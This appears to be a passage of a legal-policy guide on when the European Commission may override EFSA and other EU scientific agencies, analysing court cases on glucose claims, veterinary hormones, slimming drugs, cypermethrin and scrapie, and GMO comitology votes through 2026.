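NutraIngredients' *EU court backs Commission ban of five glucose health claims* (2016) reports that the member states worried about what the claims would tell consumers about sugar. In January 2015 the Commission refused all five claims without questioning EFSA's finding. It objected that they encouraged people to eat sugar while national and international authorities were advising them to eat less, so consumers would receive a contradictory and ambiguous message. The Commission also considered authorising the claims with conditions of use or warnings, but concluded that the message would still be confusing. The member states' representatives supported the refusal by consensus.

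Dextro sued and lost in the General Court in March 2016, and the European Court of Justice dismissed its appeal in June 2017. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Dextro Energy GmbH & Co. KG v Commission* (2017), summarises the reasoning. EFSA's only task was to check whether the claims had scientific support and whether their wording met certain criteria. The Commission, as risk manager, also had to consider EU legislation and other legitimate factors. Since generally accepted nutrition principles advise the average consumer to eat less sugar, the Commission could treat claims that mentioned only the benefits of glucose as misleading.

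Because the Commission accepted EFSA's opinion, Dextro could not win with its best evidence, which showed that glucose supplies energy. The ground for the override also fitted the law, which regulates what companies tell consumers about food.

Policy reasons still need factual support. The Commission's refusal depended on broad agreement among health authorities that people eat too much sugar, and a similar refusal would be much harder to defend if nutrition experts were divided. The General Court reasoned from the average consumer, although Dextro had aimed three of the five claims at healthy, active adults used to endurance training, for whom the advice to eat less sugar is less obviously right. An official drafting a similar refusal should address such a group separately, for example by explaining that a supermarket label reaches everyone who picks up the packet.

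### A policy reason that the law did not allow

The Commission had relied unsuccessfully on a policy reason seventeen years earlier, in the Court of First Instance's *Lilly Industries Ltd v Commission of the European Communities* (1998). Lilly had developed Optiflex 640, a growth hormone that makes dairy cows produce more milk. Before a company could market a drug for farm animals, the Commission had to decide how much of its residue was acceptable in food. It did this by placing the active substance in one of four annexes to a 1990 regulation. In January 1993, the EU's committee on veterinary medicines concluded that Optiflex posed no risk to people who ate meat or drank milk from treated cows. It recommended Annex II, which listed substances that needed no residue limit.

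In May 1996 the Commission rejected Lilly's request because the Council had banned the sale of such hormones in the EU until the end of 1999. The 1990 regulation covered substances "intended" for the market, and the Commission argued that nobody could intend to market a substance that was illegal to sell. It did not dispute the committee's opinion.

The court rejected this. A company can intend to sell a product once a temporary ban ends, and Lilly clearly did. The 1990 regulation existed to protect public health, whereas the Council had imposed its ban for socio-economic reasons, and nothing in the regulation allowed the Commission to take such a ban into account. Because the committee had all the necessary information and had given a favourable opinion, the Commission was obliged to draft a regulation listing the substance and send it to the member states' committee. The court annulled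 the refusal.

The moratorium was a valid reason to refuse marketing authorisation, which was a separate procedure from listing the residue. The laws on marketing authorisations expressly required the authorities to refuse a veterinary medicine whose use other EU law prohibited, so the Commission could have listed the residue without letting Optiflex onto the market.

The Commission also argued that listing the hormone would confuse consumers, who might think it was now legal. The court answered in one sentence that the Commission could easily inform the public that the ban was still in force. A similar argument succeeded in *Dextro Energy*, partly because the Commission had considered warnings and explained why they would not be enough. More importantly, the confusion there came from the claims the Commission was asked to authorise.

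A favourable opinion under this regulation did not always tie the Commission's hands, although *Lilly* might suggest that it did. In *Commission of the European Communities v CEVA Santé Animale SA* (2005), a dispute about progesterone, another hormone, the European Court of Justice held that in delicate and controversial cases the Commission must have enough discretion and time to have the science re-examined. The veterinary medicines committee had twice recommended progesterone for Annex II, but in 1999 another EU scientific committee concluded that no safe threshold could be set for any of six hormones, including progesterone. An official who can point to a conflicting opinion from a second expert body is therefore in a much stronger position than the Commission was in *Lilly*, where the experts did not disagree.

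### Artegodan and the slimming drugs

The *Artegodan* case concerned drugs that make people feel full sooner and belong to the same broad family as amphetamines. The Commission followed its committee's latest opinion, so the case was not an override in the usual sense. But that opinion reversed an earlier one on the same drugs, and the judgment is the best guide to what an institution needs to replace one scientific finding with another.

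In 1995, Germany asked the EU's committee on human medicines to examine the drugs because it suspected them of causing primary pulmonary hypertension, a lung disease that is usually fatal. In its July 1996 report, the committee accepted that an international study had proved the link, and noted that the risk rose when treatment lasted more than three months. Patients lost 2 to 5 kg on average in the short term and regained the weight as soon as they stopped taking the drugs. The committee still thought the benefits outweighed the risks, provided the companies changed the product information, and the Commission agreed.

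In August 1999 the committee changed its mind, although its view of the risks and its data on weight loss were the same as before. It now said that an obesity drug had to work in the long term, and that this requirement reflected a consensus among doctors. On 9 March 2000 the Commission ordered the member states to withdraw the drugs and annexed the committee's conclusions as its justification.

Artegodan and other manufacturers sued, and the Court of First Instance annulled the withdrawals. It held that the Commission had no power over these authorisations, which national authorities had granted, and that it had in any case not met the conditions for withdrawal.

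The court held that the authority bears the burden of proof while an authorisation is valid. The authority must produce "solid and convincing evidence" that reasonably raises doubts about safety or efficacy, but it does not have to settle the scientific uncertainty. The evidence must be new, unless the authority acknowledges in detail that it assessed the drug wrongly the first time. A change in medical consensus is not enough unless it is based on new data.

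The judges then read the guidelines that the committee had cited as proof of the consensus, and found neither new data nor the new standard in them. In its 1997 guidance note, the committee said that treatment should aim for lasting weight loss, but it had said so in almost the same words in 1996. Another passage dealt with trials of new drugs, and the British and American guidelines mostly discussed the treatment of obesity as a whole, including diet. One Scottish passage came closer to the new standard, but it concerned side effects.

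The Commission could have defended the withdrawal better by producing a new study, or by admitting that it had been wrong in 1996 to count a temporary loss of a few kilos as a benefit and explaining why. It might also have said that it no longer accepted a risk of fatal lung disease for so small a benefit. The court noted that neither the committee nor the Commission claimed to have changed its view of the acceptable risk, but did not decide whether such a change would have been enough to justify the withdrawal.

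The court ruled against withdrawing drugs with a deadly side effect and a small benefit, because the evidence against them was old. That result is easy to dislike, but authorisations lasted only five years, and the authorities could reassess a drug when the company applied for renewal. Companies also need some protection against a regulator that changes its mind about an approved drug without new evidence.

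### Faults in a statement of reasons

The easiest fault to detect is a failure to address one of the agency's findings. The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a federation of campaign groups, makes this kind of complaint in *PFHxA* (2023), about a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. ECHA's committees gave their opinion on a restriction in December 2021, and in June 2023 the Commission proposed a much weaker version. EEB accepts that the Commission may diverge from the opinion, but says it disregarded the committees' justifications. This is a campaigner's reading, which can be tested by comparing the Commission's annex with the opinion.

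A statement can also fall short by citing a study without explaining why it outweighs the agency's opinion. The title and date of a new paper prove very little, so the institution should say whether the study is larger or better designed than the ones the agency used, whether the agency had seen it, and what the agency thought of it. The institution should also check that any document it cites supports the point. In *Artegodan* the court asked the Commission to identify the passages that contained the new standard, and the Commission could not find any.

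A policy choice presented as science can be hard to spot. One test is to ask whether perfect data would end the disagreement. Perfect data on the slimming drugs would show how much weight patients lose and how many fall ill, but people could still disagree about whether the weight loss was worth the danger. The Commission presented its change of mind as a finding that the drugs did not work, so it had to meet a scientific standard of proof, and it had no new scientific evidence. In *Lilly* it made a related mistake by presenting a political ban as a defect in the company's application.

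Finally, an institution may think of its best reason only after someone sues. In one of the *Artegodan* cases, the Commission's defence mentioned two newer obesity drugs, orlistat and sibutramine, which patients could take for a year or more. The argument was promising because a drug's risks are harder to justify when a better treatment exists. A preparatory report had mentioned the drugs, but neither the committee's opinions nor the Commission's decisions did. The court found no sign that the drugs had influenced the outcome, and gave the argument no weight.

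### A model statement of reasons

The following statement concerns Lumarin, an additive that keeps packaged ham pink. EFSA has given a favourable opinion, but the Commission wants to refuse to authorise it. The additive and all the figures are invented.

> (1) In its opinion of 14 March, EFSA concluded that Lumarin raises no safety concern at the proposed level of 1 gram per kilogram of ham. EFSA set an acceptable daily intake of 2 mg per kilogram of body weight and estimated that the children who eat the most ham would take in 1.4 mg.

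The statement of reasons begins with the agency's conclusion and the findings behind it, including any that weaken the Commission's case. Copying the agency's figures is safer than paraphrasing them, since a court may compare the statement with the agency's opinion, as it did in *Pfizer*.

> (2) The Commission accepts the acceptable daily intake and EFSA's finding that Lumarin does not damage genes. It disagrees only with the estimate of children's intake.

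This limits the dispute to how much ham children eat, so the Commission needs rival evidence only on that figure and can rely on EFSA for the toxicology.

> (3) EFSA used a survey in which the parents of 900 children recalled one day's meals. Food agencies in three member states have since weighed everything that 6,000 children ate over seven days. On their figures, one child in twenty would take in more than 2.6 mg. EFSA did not have the newer survey when it adopted its opinion. On 2 June it confirmed to the Commission that the survey's methods are sound.

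The recital explains that the new survey outweighs the old one because more children took part and because weighing food over a week is more reliable than remembering what was eaten on one day. The last sentence matters most because it shows that the Commission asked the scientists before disagreeing with them. If EFSA had criticised the survey, the Commission would have had to answer the criticism in the recital.

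> (4) A child who exceeds the acceptable daily intake for a few years will not necessarily come to harm. The Commission nevertheless considers the excess unacceptable, because Lumarin's only benefit is the colour it gives the ham and young children cannot choose to avoid it.

This is a policy choice, as the Commission openly says, so a better survey could not prove it wrong. In its first sentence, the Commission admits a point that the applicant would certainly have raised in court.

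> (5) The Commission considered a lower limit. The applicant's own tests show that Lumarin does not work below 0.9 grams per kilogram of ham. At that level, one child in twenty would still take in more than 2.3 mg.

A refusal is the most drastic option, so the Commission has to explain why a milder one would not be enough. That explanation is difficult to contest if it relies on the applicant's own tests.

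> (6) The Commission also refuses the authorisation on a separate ground that does not depend on any disagreement with EFSA. Lumarin keeps ham pink after it has begun to spoil, and shoppers use colour to judge freshness.

EU rules require that additives not mislead consumers, so the law allows this reason, and the refusal might stand on it even if a court rejected the survey. But it is the weakest part of the statement, because the Commission gives no evidence of how shoppers judge ham and does not explain why the use-by date on the packet fails to correct the impression. An official should add the evidence and the explanation before the draft goes to the member states.

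## Approving a product after the agency has found unacceptable risks

When an institution approves a product that its agency has found too risky, a mistake exposes people or wildlife to the danger the agency described. The leading case concerns cypermethrin, an insecticide used on crops across the EU. In 2018 EFSA found that it posed high risks to wildlife. The Commission renewed its approval in 2021 because it decided that conditions of use would reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Pesticide Action Network Europe (PAN Europe), a campaign group, asked the Commission to reconsider and sued when it refused. The General Court dismissed the action in February 2024, but in December 2025 the European Court of Justice found for PAN Europe on most of the main points (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025).

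### EFSA's critical areas of concern

The Commission approves a pesticide's active substance, the ingredient that kills the pest, for the whole EU, and national authorities then authorise each product that contains it. The 2009 pesticides regulation allows approval only if, under realistic conditions, at least one representative use (a particular product on a particular crop) does no harm to human or animal health and has no unacceptable effect on the environment. The applicant has to prove this. One member state writes a first assessment, EFSA reviews it, and the Commission drafts a decision that takes the assessment and the review into account.

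EFSA's most serious finding about a pesticide is called a "critical area of concern". EFSA makes this finding when it has enough information for an assessment but cannot conclude that even one representative use is likely to be safe. It also does so when missing data prevent a detailed assessment and a simpler one cannot show that any such use is likely to be safe, or when the substance is unlikely to meet the approval criteria on current knowledge.

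In July 2018 EFSA identified four critical areas of concern for cypermethrin. It found a high risk to aquatic organisms, honeybees, and arthropods (insects, spiders and similar animals) living outside the sprayed field. It also lacked information about the batches that the companies had used in their ecological studies, so it could not confirm that the tested material matched the material in the product.

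Farmers were already using the insecticide. The Commission had approved it in 2005, and the approval was due to expire in February 2016. Because the reassessment was late, the Commission kept extending the approval a year at a time.

### The conditions in the 2021 renewal

In January 2019 the Commission proposed to renew the approval for autumn and winter use only, to protect bees and aquatic life. Farmers would also have had to prevent 95% of spray drift, the droplets that the wind carries off the field. A majority of member states refused to support a renewal with these limits, so the Commission asked EFSA to advise on measures that would make the product safer to use.

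EFSA advised in its September 2019 statement that the risk to bees would be low if farmers kept flowering weeds out of the crop, did not spray crops in flower and cut spray drift by 54%. The risk to aquatic organisms and to arthropods outside the field would be low only if farmers cut drift by more than 95%. EFSA added that the available studies did not cover use in autumn, one of the two seasons to which the Commission had proposed limiting the insecticide.

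After many more committee meetings, the Commission renewed the approval on 24 November 2021, until 31 January 2029. It classed cypermethrin as a candidate for substitution, a category for substances the EU would like to replace. The renewal did not prohibit autumn spraying. For outdoor use, it required measures to keep the amount of cypermethrin reaching the land beside the field at or below 5.8 milligrams per hectare, the level that EFSA associated with a low risk to arthropods. A farmer cannot see this amount, which is less than a millionth of a gram per square metre, so the limit has to be translated into nozzle types, wind limits and unsprayed strips. The Commission left this to the national authorities.

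### What the Commission must prove

When the Commission relies on mitigation to approve a product, it accepts the agency's finding that the product is dangerous in ordinary use but claims that the conditions of approval will remove the danger. Risk managers choose the conditions, but the Commission needs scientific evidence that they will work, because that is a question of fact.

Both courts accepted broadly the same rule, which the Court of Justice stated in paragraph 102. If an assessment has identified critical areas of concern, the Commission cannot in principle depart from it without breaching the precautionary principle, unless someone has adequately shown that mitigation measures bring the substance within the approval criteria. Before approving the substance, the Commission must establish that the measures reduce the risk in practice, not only in theory, for at least one representative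 use.

The pesticides regulation requires more of the Commission than *Pfizer* required of the Council, because the law specifies what the evidence must show. The Court of Justice has said that nobody may presume a pesticide is harmless.

PAN Europe had asked for a stricter rule that would make EFSA's scientific conclusions final. The court refused. The regulation requires the Commission to take account of the member state's first assessment as well as EFSA's conclusions, and the Commission has wide discretion when the two conflict. But it must explain why it prefers the member state's view, particularly if EFSA had already considered that view and was still concerned.

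### Why the General Court accepted the renewal

According to the General Court's press release, *Plant protection products* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2024), EFSA's critical areas of concern did not prevent the Commission from renewing the approval with conditions, because the institutions have discretion to decide how much risk is acceptable. The official summary, *Pesticide Action Network Europe (PAN Europe) contre Commission européenne* (General Court of the EU, 2024), adds that the Commission may tolerate more risk to the environment than to human or animal health.

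This is defensible as a statement of law, and the General Court also said that mitigation had to work "actually and not theoretically". The weakness was in how it applied that rule. PAN Europe argued that the Commission had relied on the word of a few member states that farmers could achieve the necessary reduction in drift. The General Court replied that the Commission had not trusted them blindly, because it had stated that the member states' committee had identified a safe use. The court added that national authorities would ultimately check whether the measures were practicable, and could not authorise the product if the measures were not.

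That last point has some force, since a use that cannot meet the limit remains illegal even though the active substance has EU approval. But the regulation requires proof of a safe use at both the EU and national stages. If the Commission could leave that proof to national authorities, the EU stage would add very little.

On the batches, the General Court relied on a 2019 email from the member state responsible for the first assessment, which said its checks had shown that the old and new materials were equivalent. It also said that national authorities could fill the remaining data gap, or that the Commission could do so at the next renewal.

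### Why the Court of Justice disagreed

PAN Europe appealed. On 5 June 2025 Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who gives the judges an independent opinion before they decide, recommended that they set aside the General Court's judgment. PAN Europe welcomed her opinion in *EU Court Advocate General considers EU re-approval of pesticide cypermethrin unlawful* (PAN Europe), but she did not accept all of the group's arguments. According to its *Advocate General slams Commission's handling of Cypermethrin case* (PAN Europe), she found it had not been shown that the required data established hormone-disrupting properties.

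In its judgment of 18 December, the Court of Justice adopted much of her reasoning. It found no evidence in the Commission's decision or the case file that the committee had identified a safe use. The Commission had argued that a favourable committee vote necessarily meant that a safe use existed. It had also noted that the minutes of an October 2021 meeting recorded only Germany as doubting that the drift measures were realistic, and inferred that every other member state thought they were.

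The court rejected the inference. One government's objection does not prove that the others had evidence for the opposite view, and officials may vote for a renewal for many reasons. This fits the *Pfizer* ruling, where the judges refused to accept a discussion among government representatives as a substitute for scientific advice.

The Commission's only scientific source for the condition was EFSA's 2019 statement. EFSA had calculated what reduction in drift would be enough, but had not found that farmers could achieve it. It had warned that a reduction of more than 95% would be "challenging in practice" because of the wind and uneven ground. The Commission treated EFSA's safe level of exposure as proof that farmers could reach it.

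### Could farmers meet the figures?

EFSA's figures are worse for the Commission than "more than 95%" suggests. For cereals and rapeseed in winter and spring, the overall risk to arthropods outside the field becomes acceptable only if drift falls by at least 99.3%. The guidance that EFSA followed counted reductions only up to 95%. A 95% reduction still leaves 5% of the drift, about seven times the acceptable maximum of 0.7%.

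EFSA calculated that a 150-metre buffer zone, an unsprayed strip along the edge of uncultivated land, would achieve the 99.3%. A square field of 10 hectares is about 316 metres across, so if it borders a hedge or meadow on one side, the strip takes up nearly half of it. If it has uncultivated land on two opposite sides, the farmer can spray only a 16-metre band down the middle. With uncultivated land all round, a square field would have to cover about 105 hectares before the farmer could spray half of it. Pests in the unsprayed part would survive, so few farmers would see much point in spraying at all.

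On the available data, EFSA found that even a 250-metre buffer, which would cut drift by 99.6%, would not reduce the risk from use on potatoes to an acceptable level.

Better equipment could shorten the buffer. If special nozzles stopped 90% of the drift, the buffer would have to stop 93% of what remained. That might be possible on flat land with little wind, and a few very large farms might manage the full 150 metres. The Commission needed only one safe representative use, so it did not have to show that every cereal farmer in Europe could comply. It might have won with field trials of a particular nozzle and buffer on winter wheat, or with records from a member state where farmers already used such measures, especially if EFSA had reviewed them. It produced no such evidence, although more than two years had passed between EFSA's statement and the renewal.

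The measures for bees show how mitigation can justify an override. EFSA itself had said they would be enough. They depend on steps a farmer can take and an inspector can check, such as not spraying a crop in flower. The 54% reduction in drift is well within the 95% that the guidance allowed. The critical areas of concern that PAN Europe raised in its appeal did not include bees.

### Impurities, missing data and the untested product

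The companies' new batches contained impurities that had not been in the material used for the first approval. EFSA had received only predictions based on the impurities' chemical structure, and these could not rule out damage to genes. The Commission then raised the minimum purity of cypermethrin from 900 to 920 grams per kilogram and capped one impurity, hexane, at 5 grams per kilogram. This still allows up to 75 grams per kilogram of the other impurities, which were the ones that concerned EFSA. The Court of Justice found no explanation of how greater purity addressed that concern.

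The Commission also said that EFSA had "confirmed" that hexane was the only impurity that mattered. In its published conclusions, EFSA had said that the data did not allow it to assess the other impurities. An official who relies on an agency's change of mind must have it in writing, but the Commission referred to later exchanges with EFSA without identifying a date, letter or report in its decision. The member state also acknowledged the data gap in its email.

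The General Court had made a related mistake by answering a concern about the impurities with the observation that cypermethrin itself was unlikely to damage genes. The Court of Justice held that the Commission had neither examined the evidence carefully nor given adequate reasons. It relied on the principle from *Technische Universität München*, the microscope case, that procedural guarantees matter more when an institution has wide discretion.

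The Commission also erred by agreeing to receive required information after the renewal. Cypermethrin is a mixture of eight isomers, molecules made of the same atoms in different arrangements, and EU rules require applicants to report how toxic each one is relative to the others. EFSA found that the companies had not done so. The Commission renewed the approval and gave them until 15 December 2023 to supply the figures as "confirmatory information". The court held that the Commission cannot use this procedure for data that the law requires in the original application. Otherwise a company could sell its product before completing the safety file.

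The judges also found no proof that anyone had assessed the long-term toxicity of Cypermethrin 500 EC, the product in the application. The Commission relied on safety data sheets for each ingredient and on the absence of any concern raised by EFSA or the member state. But data sheets for separate ingredients do not show their combined effects, and EFSA and the member state may have raised no concern because they never examined the question. National authorisations were not proof either, since they might be decades old. The Commission said that a confidential volume of the file contained the assessment. The General Court had accepted this without asking to see the volume, and had then criticised PAN Europe, which had no access to it, for failing to raise a plausible doubt.

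### Where PAN Europe lost

The Court of Justice's rejection of several of PAN Europe's arguments shows how much discretion the Commission keeps. EFSA had found signs that cypermethrin acts through the hormone system but lacked the data for a firm conclusion. The court held that the Commission could still decide, from the EFSA conclusions and the first assessment, that cypermethrin did not meet one of the legal criteria for a hormone disruptor, a harmful effect on health. It also held that a gap in the data does not always prevent renewal.

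PAN Europe also listed 24 data gaps that EFSA had recorded. The court answered that because EFSA had not treated them as critical areas of concern, PAN Europe had to explain why they made renewal unlawful, and it had not. The group's complaints about aquatic organisms failed mainly for procedural reasons. On appeal, it could not reopen the General Court's reading of EFSA's remarks about autumn spraying, and it had raised an argument about water law too late. The judges therefore never decided whether the conditions would protect life in streams and ponds in practice, although EFSA had said that these animals too needed a reduction of more than 95%.

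EFSA's choice of label thus has legal consequences. The Commission may weigh a missing study along with everything else if EFSA records it as an ordinary data gap, but must prove that the problem is solved if EFSA calls it a critical area of concern. A campaign group that disagrees with EFSA itself is in an even weaker position. European Law Blog's *A Toxic Relationship?* discusses the group Antidote Europe's failed challenge to the renewed approval of the weedkiller glyphosate, for which the Commission had relied on EFSA's work.

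This gives the agency considerable influence over the outcome, and one can object that its scientists now exercise part of a power that the law gave to the Commission. The objection is weaker because EFSA applies the label under published criteria that closely follow the legal conditions for approval, and because the Commission can still respond with evidence.

### The sheep and goat rules

In *France v Commission*, the Commission successfully defended a relaxation of safety rules before the General Court in 2011 and, on appeal, before the European Court of Justice in 2013. The case concerned scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats related to BSE. Under the earlier EU rules, a confirmed case generally led to the destruction of the whole flock or its genetically susceptible animals. In 2007 and 2008 the Commission allowed farmers to send other animals from the flock to slaughter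 for human consumption instead, if laboratory tests ruled out BSE and the older animals passed a rapid test.

France objected that the science was too uncertain, and advice from its own food safety agency supported this objection. The president of the court suspended the disputed rules while the case was pending. EFSA had found no evidence linking scrapie to human disease, and BSE was the only disease of this kind known to pass from animals to people, but EFSA could not rule out that others might. It considered the tests for telling BSE from scrapie reliable, though not perfect.

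The General Court held that institutions may relax a protective measure when new knowledge changes their assessment of the risk. A relaxation breaches the precautionary principle only if the resulting risk exceeds the level the institutions consider acceptable for society. France had not shown that the Commission made a manifest error.

The Commission won the case about an incurable human brain disease because its position on the science was close to EFSA's. EFSA considered a danger to people unproven but could not rule it out, and the Commission decided to accept that remaining doubt. In the cypermethrin case, EFSA had found a high risk, and the Commission claimed to have removed it. The severity of the possible harm does not explain the different outcomes, since the brain disease is worse than the loss of insects at the edge of a field.

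The control measures differed too, in whether they were known to be feasible. Laboratories were already running rapid tests on slaughtered sheep, while the Commission had no evidence that any farm had achieved the drift reduction that cypermethrin required. The Commission also had more discretion under the animal disease legislation. Under the pesticides regulation, the applicant must prove safety before approval, so an unresolved doubt can prevent renewal.

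*France v Commission* is therefore a weak precedent for approving a product against a negative opinion. It supports an institution that accepts a small, uncertain risk the agency has described, but not one that merely asserts that a serious risk has gone away.

### After the judgment

The Court of Justice annulled the Commission's 2022 refusal to reconsider the renewal, on four points. The renewal itself stood because PAN Europe had challenged only the refusal, so cypermethrin remained approved. On the day of the judgment, the group said in *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved* (PAN Europe) that the ruling should lead to the withdrawal of the approval. The judges had found that the Commission had not proved that the insecticide met the criteria, but they had not ruled out that some use could meet them.

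The Commission took almost seven months to reply. On 13 July 2026 it sent the group a new decision on its request, *Décision de la Commission relative à la demande de réexamen interne* (European Commission, 2026). According to PAN Europe's *European Commission delays ban on cypermethrin despite EU Court judgement*, the Commission announced that it would open a review under Article 21 of the pesticides regulation. This article allows it to re-examine an approval in light of new scientific and technical knowledge, and the review can end in a ban. Martin Dermine, PAN Europe's director, called the reply "unacceptable" because the court had already examined the evidence and found the renewal unlawful.

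PAN Europe has the better argument against the Commission's choice of an Article 21 review, unless the review is quick. The regulation requires proof of safety before approval, and the review leaves the insecticide on sale while the Commission looks for proof that it should have had in 2021. The approval expires in January 2029, so a slow review would achieve little. There is still a case for the review, because Article 21 is the ordinary route for withdrawing an approval and gives the manufacturers a chance to comment. They would probably sue if the Commission withdrew the approval without it.

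The Bulgarian broadcaster BNT, reporting an analysis by the German journalists at BR Data, says that the Commission has seldom used Article 21, even when scientific evidence was available. Chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that can harm children's brain development, went through an Article 21 procedure, but the EU banned it only when its approval came up for renewal.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to end routine renewals for most pesticides and rely on targeted reviews. *Tests stoppten 50 Pestizide*, an article in the German newspaper taz, found that about 50 substances had lost their approval in routine reassessments since 2011. The Commission replies that constant reassessment overloads the authorities and delays new pesticides, which it expects to be less harmful, and that standards will remain high. Substances that the EU regards as especially hazardous would still come up for review.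 For the others, a condition that does not work could stay in force indefinitely, since the renewal procedure led EFSA to identify its concerns about cypermethrin.

PAN Europe alleged in a May 2026 letter to the Commission, *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide Regulation* (PAN Europe, 2026), that the Commission had also relied on unvalidated mitigation measures when it renewed abamectin, captan and quinoline-8-ol. It also said that the measures in a pending proposal on the weedkiller mecoprop-P do not deal adequately with the risk to children. In a separate commentary, *EU Court rulings should lead to better regulation of pesticides* (PAN Europe), it said that neither the cypermethrin judgment nor two other recent rulings had yet changed regulatory practice. These are a litigant's claims, and each would need checking against EFSA's conclusions on the substance concerned.

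The group also wrote to EFSA on the same day, asking it to apply the rulings (PAN Europe, 2026). It wants EFSA to declare a critical area of concern whenever nobody can assess a product's long-term toxicity, which would oblige the Commission to respond with evidence. EFSA does not appear to have replied publicly. PAN Europe also reports that Belgium granted a derogation in 2026 for uses of cypermethrin that the EU has prohibited since 2021.

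## Getting a decision through the member states' committee: the GMO deadlocks

After writing its reasons, the Commission must put its draft decision on a product to officials from the member states before adopting it, and their resistance can change the result. In 2019 the Commission dropped a plan to restrict cypermethrin to autumn and winter after most of the officials refused to support it. On genetically modified organisms (GMOs), the officials almost never reach a majority for or against. The Commission then decides alone, and on imports of GM food and feed it has consistently sided with EFSA.

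### The two votes

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets out the procedure. For GM food, the Standing Committee on Plants, Animals, Food and Feed votes on the Commission's draft. It normally meets at least 14 days after receiving the draft. A Commission official chairs the meeting but has no vote. Until the vote, any member can suggest changes and the chair can amend the draft. The chair is supposed to look for a version with the widest possible support.

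The committee approves or rejects the draft by qualified majority, which takes at least 55% of the member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If neither supporters nor opponents reach both figures, the result is "no opinion". For a draft that concerns the protection of health, the votes have these effects:

| Result | In the first committee | In the Appeal Committee |
|---|---|---|
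| Qualified majority for the draft | The Commission must adopt it | The Commission must adopt it |
| Qualified majority against | The Commission may not adopt it, but can amend it or go to the Appeal Committee | The Commission may not adopt it |
| No opinion | The Commission may not adopt it, but can amend it or go to the Appeal Committee | The Commission may adopt it |

After a failed first vote, the Commission has two months to bring an amended draft back to the same committee, or one month to refer the draft to the Appeal Committee. The Appeal Committee also consists of representatives of all the member states, usually more senior ones. It meets between two and six weeks after the referral and votes under the same majority rule.

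Under the regulation, the Commission "may" adopt a draft on which the Appeal Committee has given no opinion, but it does not have to. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council added that in sensitive fields such as food safety the Commission should, as far as possible, avoid going against any "predominant position" in the Appeal Committee that opposes the draft. They did not define "predominant position".

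The older rules left the Commission less choice. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 28 June 1999* (1999), a deadlocked draft went to the Council, and ministers had at most three months to approve or oppose it by qualified majority. If they did neither, the Commission had to adopt it. When the officials voted on Bt-11, a sweet corn with a built-in insecticide, six countries were for it, six were against and three abstained, and the Times Higher Education's *Member States fail to agree on new GM authorisation* reported that the draft would go to the agriculture ministers. In a later vote on a GM maize, ministers also fell short of a qualified majority, which then took 255 of the 345 weighted votes. Supporters had 171 and opponents 138, according to the French campaigning news service Inf'OGM.

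The 2011 regulation replaced the Council with the Appeal Committee. The European Commission (2016) called referral to the Appeal Committee "a rather exceptional step" in its report on the new system, but referral is routine for GMOs.

### How an abstention counts

In 2017 the member states voted on a draft decision to authorise a GMO, and Inf'OGM published their positions. Fifteen states with 45.16% of the EU's population voted against, including France, Italy and Poland. Twelve states with 38.78% voted in favour, including the United Kingdom, Spain and the Netherlands. Germany is on neither list. EUbusiness' *Germany abstained in vote on import of new genetically engineered soybeans* (2017) reported the same split for a vote on 12 July that year, with Germany the only country to abstain.

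A qualified majority required 16 of the EU's 28 member states at the time. The supporters were four states short and had far too little of the population. Germany's share was the remaining 16.06%. If Germany had voted in favour, the supporters would have had 13 states and 54.84% of the population, which was still not enough. If it had voted against, the opponents would have had enough states, with 16, but only 61.22% of the population. Either way, the committee would have delivered no opinion. To reject the draft, the opponents needed Germany and another large country, such as Spain.

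Both percentages are shares of the whole EU, not of the votes cast, so a state that abstains still counts in the total that supporters need a share of. An abstention therefore makes approval as hard as a vote against does, and the effect grows with the state's population. Abstentions by large states also make it harder for opponents to reject the draft, and after two deadlocks the Commission may adopt it.

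Abstentions mattered even more in a 2020 vote on a GM maize. Fourteen states with 35% of the population opposed it, nine with 27% supported it, and four with 37% abstained, according to Franziska Achterberg, a campaigner for the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament. The EU by then had 27 members, so the 55% threshold meant 15 states. If the four had voted in favour, the draft would still have lacked a qualified majority, with 13 states and about 64% of the population. If they had voted against, 18 states with about 72% would have rejected it.

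Opponents can outnumber supporters and still fail to block an authorisation. In the Appeal Committee in 2017, 16 states voted against a herbicide-tolerant maize called DAS-40278-9, 11 voted for it and one abstained, according to Greens/EFA's *GMOs again fail to secure Member State support*. There were enough states against the maize to reject it, but they represented too small a share of the EU's population, and the Commission authorised it that summer.

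### Maize NK603 × T25

NK603 × T25 is a cross between two GM maize lines, one that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate and one that tolerates glufosinate, so a farmer can spray the crop with either. In December 2015 the Commission authorised imports for food, feed and other uses, but EU farmers may not grow it.

On 19 April 2024 a Bayer company applied to renew the authorisation. EFSA published a favourable opinion on 27 November 2025, having found no evidence of new hazards, changed exposure or scientific uncertainties that would alter its 2015 assessment. The Standing Committee voted on 27 April 2026 without a qualified majority for or against, and so gave no opinion. The Appeal Committee voted on 2 June with the same result, and the Commission renewed the authorisation on 29 June. The original ten-year term had already ended, but GM food law extends an authorisation automatically if the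 decision is late through no fault of the company.

On 8 July Parliament objected to the renewal by 460 votes to 189, with 14 abstentions, and called on the Commission to repeal it, according to the European Parliament's *Resolution on the Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1417* (2026). In *Genetically modified maize NK603 × T25* (2026), Parliament complained that EFSA had not required long-term toxicity studies and that its GMO panel does not assess herbicide residues on GM plants, even though the modification can change how a plant breaks down a herbicide. It noted that glufosinate is classified as toxic to reproduction and that its EU approval expired in 2018, and argued that imports grown with it put European farmers at a disadvantage. It also said the Commission should not authorise GMOs without a qualified majority of member states.

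The committee had also delivered no opinion on the two parent lines a few months earlier, and it delivered none on a soybean in the autumn. All eight votes in the table ended this way.

| Crop | EFSA opinion | Standing Committee | Appeal Committee | Parliament's objection | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize NK603 | 20 June 2025 | 14 October 2025 | 28 November 2025 | 16 December 2025 | Renewed 27 February 2026 |
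| Maize T25 | 8 August 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 27 January 2026 | 11 February 2026 | Renewed 10 March 2026 |
| Maize NK603 × T25 | 27 November 2025 | 27 April 2026 | 2 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | Renewed 29 June 2026 |
| Soybean MON 87769 | 19 January 2026 | 9 September 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 21 October 2026 | None by 21 October 2026 |

### Parliament's objections and the Commission's replies

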